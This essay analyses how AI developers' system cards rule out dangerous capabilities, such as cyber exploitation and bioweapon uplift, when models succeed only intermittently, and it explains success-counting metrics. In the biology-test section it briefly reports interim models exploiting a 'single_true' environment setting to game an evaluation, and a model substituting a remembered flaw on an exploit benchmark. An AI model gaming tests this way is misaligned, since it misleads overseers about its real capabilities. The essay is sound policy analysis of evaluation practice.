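# "Cannot reliably": ruling out dangerous AI capabilities on the ground that a model succeeds only sometimes

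## How a safety report rules out a dangerous capability, and how success is counted

Companies that build the most capable AI models test each new one for abilities that could contribute to mass harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks. When they release a model, they publish a system card, a report that covers the test results, the model's safeguards and the developer's judgment of the risk. That judgment follows the developer's safety framework, a standing policy that defines capability thresholds and the steps required when a model crosses one. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer believes a model could cause or enable severe harm. A rule-out is the developer's conclusion that a model has not crossed a threshold.

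But a model may fail a task twice and succeed the third time. Some safety reports rule out a dangerous capability on the ground that the model can do part of the dangerous task, or occasionally all of it, but not reliably. Whether that is a good reason depends a good deal on how the thresholds are worded and how evaluators count successes.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed safety frameworks in 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, and nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the principle behind its own policy as "if-then", meaning that stricter safeguards must follow if a model exceeds a certain level of ability. California's Senate Bill 53, now law, requires large developers to publish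 a framework that covers how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for "measurable" risk tiers. The passages METR quotes from these two texts do not specify how often a model must succeed before it counts as capable.

### From test results to a rule-out

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows the procedure most clearly. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High must have adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical must also have them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

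Testers first try to get the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. OpenAI uses a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, the highest system settings, and the best available scaffolds (software that gives a model tools and lets it work through many steps). Even so, OpenAI treats any one round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what people may later get out of the model.

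The automated tests measure proxies for the dangerous ability. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that the model may have crossed the real threshold. Staff compile the scores into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders. If the scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. It may also find that the model has crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a round of testing by outside experts. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

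A model's success rate can affect whether it meets the indicative threshold, since a test score depends on how attempts are counted. The framework's chapter on measurement gives no figures for these scores. The success rate can also affect what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, in which panel members can give a model's unreliability whatever weight they think right.

A safety assessment can end without a firm yes or no. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and rules out Critical in cybersecurity and High in self-improvement. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), posted on August 7, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra, its next flagship, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.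 On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra the company's first Critical model. OpenAI therefore acted because it could not rule the capability out, weeks before it was ready to say that the model had it. Waiting for a positive finding sets a different burden of proof, and the two standards can lead to different decisions about a model that succeeds only now and then.

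In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but it too conceded that confident rule-outs were "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessment than it would like (Anthropic, 2026).

### The wording of the thresholds

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by "automating end-to-end cyber operations" against targets with reasonably good defences, or by finding and exploiting useful software flaws automatically. A model with tools reaches the Critical threshold if, without human intervention, it can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits" of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw that the software's makers do not yet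 know about. The model also reaches Critical if, when someone gives it nothing more than a broad goal, it can "devise and execute" new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

These definitions don't include a success rate. They describe capabilities with the verbs "automate", "identify", "develop" and "execute". The word "many" in the Critical definition refers to the number of targets, not attempts. A model with a 30% chance of breaking into each of 1,000 hardened systems would get into about 300 of them with one attempt at each, which would count as "many".

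A model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement if its effect on OpenAI's own staff is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with their situation in 2024. "Highly performant" suggests some dependability, since few people would use the phrase for an engineer whose work usually fails, but the threshold gives no number for it. The Critical threshold for self-improvement requires a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. This sets a speed but doesn't limit how many of the model's experiments may fail.

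OpenAI may soon change these definitions. It announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In late October, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still cited the April 2025 version for the definition of Critical.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers known weapons. A model meets it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophe. This wording comes from *CB Threat Models*, an independent summary of the policy, and is close to the older Anthropic threshold that METR reproduces. CB-2 covers novel weapons, and Anthropic revised it in May 2026. It previously covered help to moderately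 resourced teams with expert backing. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the model must now be able to stand in for world-leading specialists across the whole development of a new weapon. Neither paraphrase includes a success rate. "Significantly help" and "stand in for" are both matters of degree, but the second looks much more demanding, because a substitute for a leading specialist presumably has to be right about as often as the specialist.

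Anthropic's AI research threshold is based on how fast the field advances. The February 2026 text asked whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April Anthropic clarified that it meant a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities as a whole advance, not in researchers' productivity. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists updates to this threshold and the one for novel weapons among the policy changes since the previous risk report. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company has since told investors it may soon reach its threshold for "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress", though it has not identified any current model as past it. Because the threshold measures the rate of progress rather than how often a model succeeds, a model that fails at most experiments could reach it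 if the successes came fast enough.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and defines them as the "minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to cause severe harm along the main foreseeable paths. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reaches the level in version 3.0 of the framework, as METR quotes it, if it helps actors with low to medium resources in a way that results in additional "expected harm at severe scale". That definition doesn't set a success rate either. If "expected" has its statistical sense, expected harm is the probability of an outcome multiplied by its size, so an unreliable model would still count, but less than a reliable one.

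Developers can write reliability into a threshold. One of Meta's threat scenarios in the same collection involves people of low and moderate skill who can "consistently execute" complex biological laboratory protocols. The word "consistently" doesn't specify a success rate, but it makes occasional success insufficient. The OpenAI definitions above have no such word. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, Carter Musheno treats reliability as one of several aggravating factors. He calls a capability dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm", and significantly dangerous when it widens the circle of people who can do the harm or substantially increases its speed, scale, reliability or concealment. On that definition, a substantial increase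 in scale would be enough by itself.

### Four ways to count

If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, independently of its other attempts, evaluators could report several figures.

- **pass@1** is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, which is p. Evaluators usually estimate it by running n attempts, counting the c successes and dividing: c/n.
- **pass@k** is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p and all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.
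- **pass^k** is the chance that all k attempts succeed: pass^k = p^k. (The caret on the left is part of the name.)
- **best-of-n** means taking n outputs and keeping the one that a scorer, a test or a person picks as best. If s is the chance that the picker chooses a successful output when there is at least one, the success rate is s × [1 − (1 − p)^n].

Take a model with p = 0.3.

| Attempts (k) | At least one success (pass@k) | Every attempt succeeds (pass^k) |
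|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 65.7% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 83.2% | 0.24% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 0.0006% |

A model with a 30% chance of success on each attempt will almost certainly succeed at least once in ten attempts, but will almost never succeed five times in a row. A developer could accurately write in a system card that this model can do the task, that it sometimes does it, or that it cannot do it reliably, and each statement would give readers a different idea of the model. Ordinary English does not settle what "can" means in a threshold. A burglar who opens three safes in ten can open safes, but few people would say that a surgeon can perform an operation if only three in ten patients survive it.

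OpenAI counts success in more than one way in the GPT-5.6 card. In a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's training to refuse, it reports the defender's worst-case success rate. At a high attacker budget, the model has to withstand every scenario, which is similar to pass^k. In a later addition to the card on GPT-Red, an automated attacker, OpenAI reports the average success rate per attack, which is pass@1 from the attacker's side.

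The formula for pass^k also describes a task with several steps that must all succeed. OpenAI observes in the same card that severe harm "requires a chain of successful steps". With five steps and a 30% chance at each, a single run through the chain succeeds 0.24% of the time. If the attacker can check each step and try it up to ten times before moving on, the chance of success rises to about 87%. The model is equally capable in both cases, but in the second the attacker has a verifier, meaning any check, by machine or person, that distinguishes success from failure.

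Best-of-n depends on the verifier in the same way. With p = 0.3 and ten outputs, a perfect verifier gives a success rate of 97.2%, one that finds a good output half the time when there is one gives 48.6%, and one that picks at random gives 30%. In an October 2024 review of its first year under its policy, Anthropic listed as a shortcoming that some of its dangerous-capability evaluations had lacked "basic elicitation techniques such as best-of-N", though it thought the risk of having seriously underestimated the models was low.

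In practice nobody knows p, and evaluators have to estimate pass@k from n recorded attempts with c successes. The standard estimator is

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts, drawn from the record, that contain only failures. With 20 attempts, 6 successes and k = 10, it is 1,001 / 184,756, and the estimate comes to 99.5%. Putting c/n = 0.3 straight into the earlier formula gives 97.2%. Over many repetitions of the experiment that shortcut comes out too low on average, while the estimator comes out right. The matching estimate for pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k). Both need k to be no larger than n, so ten recorded attempts cannot yield a pass@100 without further assumptions. And if the record holds no successes at all, the estimate of pass@k is zero for every k, even though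 a model with a true success rate of 3% will fail twenty times running more often than not.

These formulas assume that attempts are independent and have the same p, which is often untrue, most often because the score is an average over tasks. A score of 30% on 100 tasks might mean that the model has a 30% chance on each, or that it always solves 30 of them and never solves the other 70. In the second case, the model solves 30 tasks whether it gets ten attempts at each or has to succeed five times out of five. Whenever difficulty varies between tasks, applying the formulas to the average score overstates how much retries help and understates how consistent the model is. Computing pass@k and pass^k for each task separately and then averaging avoids this error.

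Attempts can also share a cause of failure. If the model lacks a necessary fact, or settles on the same wrong plan every time, the hundredth attempt fails for the same reason as the first. Attempts can affect one another too. A failed break-in may alert the defender, who closes the hole, lowering p for the next attempt. But if a program crashes on the attacker's own machine, nobody is alerted, and the error message may well raise p for the next attempt.

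## What the safety reports say when a model sometimes succeeds

The exact phrase "cannot reliably" is hard to find, and it does not occur in the capability assessments of the GPT-5.6 card or of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3. The closest wording is OpenAI's statement in the GPT-5.6 card that its new models "do not yet reliably design and execute full post-training recipes". (Post-training is the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant.) More often, OpenAI makes the same kind of argument without the word "reliably", writing that its models solve "only a subset" of the tasks, score below an indicative threshold, or produce pieces of an attack but no complete one.

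Google DeepMind came close to saying "cannot reliably" in 2025, when it wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely" help a user through the key bottleneck stages on the way to a weapon of mass destruction. That statement would be true of a model that gets a user past a bottleneck in one conversation out of five, and also of one that always gets the user halfway. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic instead compared the model's skill with that of people. It placed the model short of CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, and well below its own researchers. A model could fall short of that standard while performing the same way every time.

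Most of the cases below come from OpenAI, so they show how one company reasons and can't settle how common the reasoning is elsewhere.

These rule-outs rest on one of three findings: the model never succeeded in any run, it succeeded in some runs but too few, or it completed parts of the task but not the whole. Each finding has different implications for what an attacker could do with the model. If the model has succeeded occasionally, more attempts will probably bring more successes. If it has completed only parts of the task, more attempts may bring nothing, but a person or another tool might supply what is missing. If it has never succeeded, the strength of that evidence depends largely on how many times the evaluators tried, and how hard. The first and third findings can overlap, since a model that gets most of the way through an attack in every run has also never succeeded.

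The table lists seven OpenAI determinations: four rule-outs and three findings that a model had crossed a threshold. They come from the GPT-5.6 card of July 9, the GPT-6 Astra card, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17. GPT-5.6 Sol is larger than the other two GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna.

| Model and date | Threshold | OpenAI's wording | Measure | Result | Verdict |
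|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Critical, cybersecurity | "did not independently produce a functional full chain exploit" | Complete exploits against real software, confirmed by a verifier | None, but several building blocks | Ruled out |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Critical, biology | "still scores below this threshold" | Picking the protein that binds; indicative threshold 30% | 7.6% | Ruled out |
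| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | High, self-improvement | "do not yet reliably design and execute full post-training recipes" | Improvement of small models on 12 tasks | Better than GPT-5.5, but uneven | Ruled out |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | High, self-improvement | "solve only a subset of difficult debugging tasks" | Share of real research bugs solved | 78.05% | Ruled out |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | High, biology | "precautionarily treated as High" | Virology questions answered correctly; indicative threshold 31% | 55.5% | Crossed |
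| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Critical, cybersecurity | "meets the Critical cybersecurity threshold" | Expert-supervised attacks on a browser and an operating system | A working exploit for each | Crossed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, November 2026 | Critical, cybersecurity | "meet the Critical threshold" | Attempts that ended in running the attacker's code | 53.5% and 50.5% | Crossed |

### Pieces of an exploit

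VulnLMP was the only cybersecurity test that OpenAI listed under the Critical threshold in the GPT-5.6 card. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol the source code of widely deployed, hardened programs, including browsers, along with a large amount of computation and software that let it follow many lines of investigation in parallel over long periods. The model had to choose where to look, write its own tools, discard misleading crashes, and try to turn a bug into something an attacker could use.

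A crash counted only as a lead. To count as more, a result had to be reproducible, and a verifier outside the model's control had to confirm its effect on security. These requirements matter because a model that investigates for days will produce many crashes and confident write-ups, most of them useless to an attacker.

Sol kept up investigations for several days at a time and found credible memory-safety flaws in hardened targets. In some cases it developed an exploitation primitive, a controlled building block of an attack, such as the ability to read or alter private memory or to redirect what the program does next. It developed a primitive from one flaw that the older GPT-5.5 had only used to crash the program. But Sol never produced a full-chain exploit, a sequence of exploits that gives an attacker control of the target, and it reached no other Critical-level outcome that the verifier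 could confirm.

OpenAI attributed the failure to Sol's poor judgment. The model searched widely enough, but it was poor at choosing which leads to pursue in depth, turning crashes into exploit primitives, and recognising bugs that could never do more than crash a program. OpenAI treated the result as evidence that Sol had High but not Critical capability.

This evidence rules out the capability more convincingly than the phrase "cannot reliably" suggests. OpenAI gave the model long runs, parallel searches and a verifier that could recognise a real success, which are the conditions most likely to reveal an occasional success, and the model never fully succeeded. But the card doesn't give the number of campaigns, so a reader can't work out how rare successes would have to be for the tests to miss them. OpenAI also limited its claim to software "in standard configurations". The campaigns involved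 supervision and redirection, but the card doesn't make clear whether people or software did the redirecting. If people did, the failure is stronger evidence, because the Critical definition concerns what a model can do without human intervention.

OpenAI extended its rule-out for Sol to GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna because both are smaller and scored lower on easier tests, such as its internal set of hacking puzzles. That inference seems reasonable as long as the smaller models fail for the same reasons as Sol, only more often.

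Irregular, a security company that tested Sol for OpenAI, set it challenges that required finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current commercial software and hardware. Sol solved 19 of 197, about one in ten, but none of the nine hardest. Its finds included a flaw in a widely deployed database system and another in a common mobile operating system. Sol could therefore sometimes build a working zero-day exploit for a real product. OpenAI still ruled out Critical, whose definition requires exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems. Whether Sol "never succeeded" or "sometimes succeeded" by that definition depends on which products count as hardened and critical, which the people applying the definition must decide.

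OpenAI's own wording is inconsistent on the same point. The card's opening summary describes Sol and Terra as "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets". Later, in explaining why it lets defenders use the models so freely, OpenAI wrote that models are better at finding and fixing flaws than at "reliably carrying out autonomous, end-to-end attacks". The first statement means that no such attack succeeded in testing, while the second would also be true of a model that succeeded one time in five. VulnLMP supports the stronger statement, so by adding "reliably" OpenAI conceded more than the test result required, and anyone who read only the later passage would misunderstand what OpenAI had found.

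In July, OpenAI repeated the framework's description of its capability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do. But in an August update on newer versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, it said it ran capability assessments at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities". That setting lets the model think as much as it can in one attempt. The model might still do better with ten attempts or with better tools, so the July description is more accurate.

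### Biology tests with a required score

OpenAI ran three tests on GPT-5.6 for the Critical threshold in biology, all about predicting or designing the behaviour of biological molecules. The models did not reach the indicative threshold on any of them.

One of the three tests came close to measuring the success rate directly. In each task the model saw five candidate proteins designed to bind to the same spot on a target. Exactly one had bound in the laboratory, but the model was not told how many to look for. OpenAI set the indicative threshold at 30% after surveying 20 independent experts, reasoning that a step with a low success rate holds back a whole project because errors compound. Another test required the model's DNA designs to beat those of a free design program in 90% of cases. The third required a correlation of at least 0.600 between the model's predictions and laboratory measurements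 of how well variants of a virus shell package genetic material.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6% on the protein test, 13.7% on the DNA test and 0.529 on the third. The first two scores technically belong with the rule-outs in which a model succeeded in some runs but too few, but they are not good evidence of much hidden ability. Someone who knew that one protein in five binds and picked at random would be right 20% of the time. Sol did not have that information, so the comparison is not exact, but 7.6% looks more like very little skill than a skill that works now and then. A single working exploit for a hardened browser, by contrast, is strong evidence of ability, because nobody produces one by guessing. An occasional success is therefore much stronger evidence in some tests than in others, and a percentage doesn't show which kind of test it came from.

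When OpenAI read the protein test transcripts for GPT-6 Astra, it also found that some interim versions had worked out how many proteins to look for from a setting in the test environment whose name contained "single_true". GPT-6 Astra itself scored 0.0%, and so did a version without the usual refusals. OpenAI retired both this test and the DNA test, whose scores depended on another program's predictions rather than laboratory results.

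It then put three new tests beside the surviving one. GPT-6 Astra failed all four.

| Test | Required score | Best result for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging of virus-shell variants (correlation) | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| Effect of mutations on a human protein (R², the share of variation explained) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Entry of bat coronaviruses into mammal cells (composite score) | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria (prediction error, lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

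These scores measure how closely the model's predictions track experimental data, not how often it succeeds. "Unreliable" here therefore means inaccurate, and running the model again would not obviously help unless the user could tell the better predictions from the worse ones. OpenAI concluded from the four failures that GPT-6 Astra did not need to be treated as Critical. The required scores are less precise than their decimals suggest. For each of the three new tests, OpenAI conceded that "setting an indicative threshold for this task is difficult", and it set the thresholds through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, plus a statistical baseline for the last test. The model missed the required scores on the coronavirus and mutation tests by enough that a modest change in them would not have altered the verdict, but it came much closer on virus packaging.

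### Most of the bugs, but not enough of them

The sentence about post-training recipes comes from the tests for AI self-improvement, where the High threshold describes a model as useful as a strong mid-career research engineer. In the relevant test, OpenAI gave the model being tested a small open-source language model, one high-end graphics chip and five hours to raise the small model's score on a chosen benchmark. The test covered 12 combinations of small model and benchmark. A score of 0 meant no improvement, and 1 meant matching the version that the small model's developer had trained to follow instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra did better than GPT-5.5, but they "often collapse to a narrow set of strategies" and could not complete a full recipe "across varied base models and downstream objectives".

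"Reliably" in that sentence refers to consistency across different tasks, not across repeated attempts at the same task. A model that improved the same four combinations every time and never improved the other eight would be unreliable in this sense, but a laboratory that needed only those four could depend on it.

The other results in the suite were mixed. Sol performed "strongly" at writing efficient code for OpenAI's own chips. It also did much better than GPT-5.5 at speeding up the training of a small language model, though OpenAI added that this exercise "does not demonstrate the ability to design, derisk, and operate frontier scale pretraining runs". A small test cannot show whether a model can run a large training project, so this caveat does not by itself support a rule-out. OpenAI did not explain how it weighed the tests against one another before concluding that all three GPT-5.6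 models fell below High. METR (2026) agreed that Sol was below the higher, Critical level, but did not treat its own time-horizon measurements of the model as robust.

GPT-6 Astra came closer. One test in the suite consists of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI reported a score of 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41 bugs, and said this was still below its indicative threshold for High. It explained that the models "still solve only a subset of difficult debugging tasks".

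Of the rule-outs in the GPT-6 Astra card, this one comes closest to treating frequent success as not enough. A model that fixes 78% of these bugs can do research debugging, so the reason for the rule-out must be either that debugging is only one part of an engineer's job or that High requires a model to fix closer to all of the bugs. OpenAI's commentary supports the second reading but gives no figure for the threshold, so readers can't tell whether Astra missed by one bug or by six. "Only a subset" is also an odd description of 78%, since it would fit 5% just as well.

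Ten weeks later OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion about a newer model. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's determination that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold for self-improvement and that the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol does not. Astra is the first model at that level that OpenAI has released to the public.

GPT-6.2 Astra did not have to arrive in a world where AI agents could do research work dependably. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers the coding agents its researchers used between March and October, agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours the figure was 35%, up from 13%. Success also varied a great deal with the kind of work:

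- monitoring training runs: 79%
- launching training runs: 35%
- writing code for the systems that serve models to users: 25%

These are not GPT-6.2 Astra's test scores and can't explain why it met the threshold when GPT-6.2 Sol did not. But they do show that OpenAI's agents, working alone, failed at more than half of the tasks a researcher could finish in a morning, only weeks before the company declared a model High in self-improvement. One possible explanation is that an assistant that fails often can still be very useful to a researcher who checks its work, and the High threshold concerns the effect on researchers. If that is the reasoning, though, it is hard to reconcile with a rule-out in September that emphasized the bugs GPT-6 Astra could not fix.

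### Thresholds crossed by models that often fail

OpenAI has repeatedly declared a threshold crossed based on results that include many failures. The clearest example is the High threshold for biology, because its tests compare the model with people. On a set of 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol was completely right on 55.5%. The human virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI had set its indicative threshold at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. On a second set, about mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures, Sol scored 48.0% against a threshold of 36.4%. It missed the threshold on a third set, with 43.5% against 54%. On the fourth, the best GPT-5.6 score was Terra's 84.1%, against a threshold of 80%. The models exceeded the threshold on three of the four tests, and OpenAI treated them as High as a precaution.

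In these tests OpenAI deliberately errs on the side of finding the capability. On the multiple-choice test that Terra passed, OpenAI also calculated the score with every refusal counted as a correct answer. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra's raw score on that test was 63.33%, which missed the threshold, but counting refusals as correct raised it to 90.00%, which passed. Scoring refusals this way credits the model with knowledge it hasn't shown, which is roughly the reverse of ruling out a capability because the model succeeds only sometimes.

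GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity is the most important counterexample. OpenAI's security staff had the model attack a widely used browser and the kernel of an operating system, the part that controls everything else. They supervised it for safety and checked its results, but could not offer ideas or steer its research. The model could run up to 64 subordinate agents at once. After 29 hours it had a chain of exploits that broke out of the browser's sandbox, the barrier meant to contain hostile code from a web page. The staff then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, and asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary account's access into greater control.

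Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that these two exploit chains led OpenAI to conclude that Astra had crossed the threshold. The card does not give the number of attempts for either target, so it shows that Astra can do these things but not how often. A single run can also include many failures. Dozens of agents can spend a day following leads that fail, and the run still counts as one success out of one if a single lead works. Evaluators use "attempt" for anything from one answer to a campaign lasting more than a day, so a success rate means little unless it is clear what counted as an attempt.

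Astra's other cyber results were good but patchy. On a new internal test with 22 targets modelled on OpenAI's own defences, it broke 10: four of the five runtimes (programs that run other programs' code), five of the fourteen file parsers and one of the three proxies that control outgoing traffic. It averaged 59% in Irregular's long attack scenarios but solved none of the seven hardest challenges in Irregular's other suite, where GPT-5.6 Sol had also solved none of the hardest challenges two months earlier. Critical capability was ruled out for Sol in July, and Astra was rated Critical in September, although both had failed against the best-defended targets. The obvious difference is that Astra had produced complete, confirmed attacks on hardened software, while Sol had produced only parts of such attacks.

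That comparison is weaker because OpenAI had meanwhile replaced VulnLMP with public benchmarks and the expert-supervised work. Nobody outside the company can therefore compare Sol and Astra on the test used to rule out Critical. Still, VulnLMP and its replacement both seem to have required a long, largely independent attack on real, hardened software.

OpenAI also retired CVE-Bench, the only cyber test in the GPT-5.6 card that it had labelled a measure of consistency. In this test, the model attacks web applications without seeing their source code. OpenAI ran each of 34 challenges three times and reported pass@1, partly because an attacker who needs many tries is easier to detect. The test applied to the High threshold, which all three GPT-5.6 models met, so OpenAI did not rely on its pass@1 score to rule out a capability. By September, scores had risen too high for the test to distinguish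 between models.

Two of the public benchmarks in the GPT-6 Astra card give credit for the best of several attempts, so in cybersecurity, at least, the card reports peak performance as well as averages. ExploitBench asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks, with five attempts at each flaw. The model gets full marks for a flaw if any attempt runs code of the attacker's choosing, which makes the top score a form of pass@5. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated, because in one case the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and then used a different one it remembered from training. For SRE-Bench, a newly added test of working out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reported both pass@1 and pass@4. At pass@4, Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

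The GPT-6.2 models continued the pattern in November. OpenAI tested them on flaws in Chrome and its JavaScript engine that had become public between June and August 2026, too recently for GPT-6 Astra to have learned about them in training. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts, GPT-6.2 Sol in 50.5% and the older GPT-6 Astra in 31.5%. Again, no model solved any of the 15 hardest challenges in Irregular's tests. OpenAI rated both new models Critical, as it had GPT-6 Astra, which failed more than two-thirds of its attempts on the Chrome test.

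## What launch announcements report about the same models

On July 9, OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 system card and a launch post, *GPT‑5.6* (2026). In the post, it called GPT-5.6 its "strongest cybersecurity model yet" and its "strongest model yet for accelerating AI research". In the card, it concluded that the model did not reach Critical in cybersecurity or High in AI self-improvement. Anyone who reads both may suspect that OpenAI counts a model's best results when it wants customers but requires consistency when it decides whether the model is dangerous.

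### What would count as a double standard

A developer applies a double standard if it tells customers that a model can do something and writes in its safety report that the model cannot, when the two tasks are alike and the model succeeds about equally often at both. Suppose a model breaks into 40% of a set of test systems. The developer applies a double standard if it advertises those break-ins and then rules out the capability because the model failed to break into the other 60%. But if the advertised break-ins were all on poorly defended systems, and the model got into none of the well-defended ones, the two documents describe different results and don't contradict each other.

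A developer could also slant both documents without contradicting itself, by quoting pass@5 to customers and pass@1 in the safety report from the same runs. Both figures would be accurate, but the developer would have chosen them to make the model look more capable to customers than in the safety report.

"Strongest yet" compares a model with earlier models, while a capability threshold is a fixed level, so a model can be the strongest yet and still fall below the threshold. To find a contradiction between a launch announcement and the developer's claim that the model falls below the threshold, a reader has to look at the scores and at how the developer produced them.

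The five pairs below all come from OpenAI, so the verdicts don't extend to Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

| Model and subject | Launch post | System card | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, exploits | 73.5% on ExploitBench, 33.7% on ExploitGym | Same tests, plus a harder one with no complete exploit; below Critical | No double standard |
| GPT-6 Astra, exploits | 100% on ExploitBench | Same test and score; Critical | No double standard |
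| GPT-5.6 Sol, AI research | "accelerating internal research across the board" | Same tests; below High | Partly mixed standards |
| GPT-6 Astra, software work | 74.1% on DeepSWE; "best model for software engineering" | 78.05% of research bugs; "only a subset"; below High | Mixed wording, different tasks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, biology | 28.7% on GeneBench Pro | 7.6% on a protein test; below Critical | Not comparable |

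### Exploits

Sol's 73.5% on ExploitBench includes credit for partial progress, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's report in the card of no complete exploit against hardened software. OpenAI explained in the card that the benchmark breaks each flaw into 16 capabilities, from reaching the vulnerable code to running code of the attacker's choosing, and that the score combines the capabilities the model showed across its five attempts. A model that showed 12 of the 16 on every flaw would score 75% without completing a single exploit.

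Sol scored 33.7% on ExploitGym, which gives no partial credit. But the model starts with a description of the flaw and an input that already triggers it. In VulnLMP, the test used to rule out Critical capability, Sol had to find the flaws itself in hardened software. Its VulnLMP campaigns lasted days, while ExploitGym had a six-hour limit. If OpenAI had wanted a low score for the safety report and a high one for customers, it would presumably have allowed more time on ExploitGym than on VulnLMP.

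OpenAI also disclosed the limitation to customers. It wrote in the launch post that the models do not cross the Critical threshold, but it described what they can't do only in the softer of the card's two wordings, which includes "reliably". The Decoder had reported earlier, during the limited preview, that Sol had never produced a full exploit chain on its own in tests with Chromium and Firefox. At the time, OpenAI was promoting Sol as competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview on ExploitBench.

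The launch post makes Sol look better in other ways. OpenAI wrote that Sol "almost doubles" GPT-5.5's peak pass rate on ExploitGym, from 15.1% to 24.9% with two hours per task, but that is a 65% increase. The table further down lists Sol's six-hour score, 33.7%, next to the same 15.1% for GPT-5.5. Unless GPT-5.5 gained nothing from four extra hours, the table compares the two models under different time limits. OpenAI also left CVE-Bench, the test it used in the card to measure consistency, out of the launch table. The GPT-5.6 models did only "slightly better" on that test than their predecessors. These choices exaggerate Sol's lead over an older model, but OpenAI didn't use them to describe a success as a failure.

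In September, OpenAI used the same peak results to promote GPT-6 Astra and to classify it as dangerous. The launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertised a 100% score on ExploitBench. Two days earlier, OpenAI had cited that score among its reasons for rating the model Critical, along with attacks its experts had supervised. One of those attacks ran commands on the host computer as soon as the browser opened a web file. OpenAI did not require Astra to repeat the attack a set number of times. Here OpenAI gave peak performance full weight in its safety assessment, the reverse of what the charge predicts.

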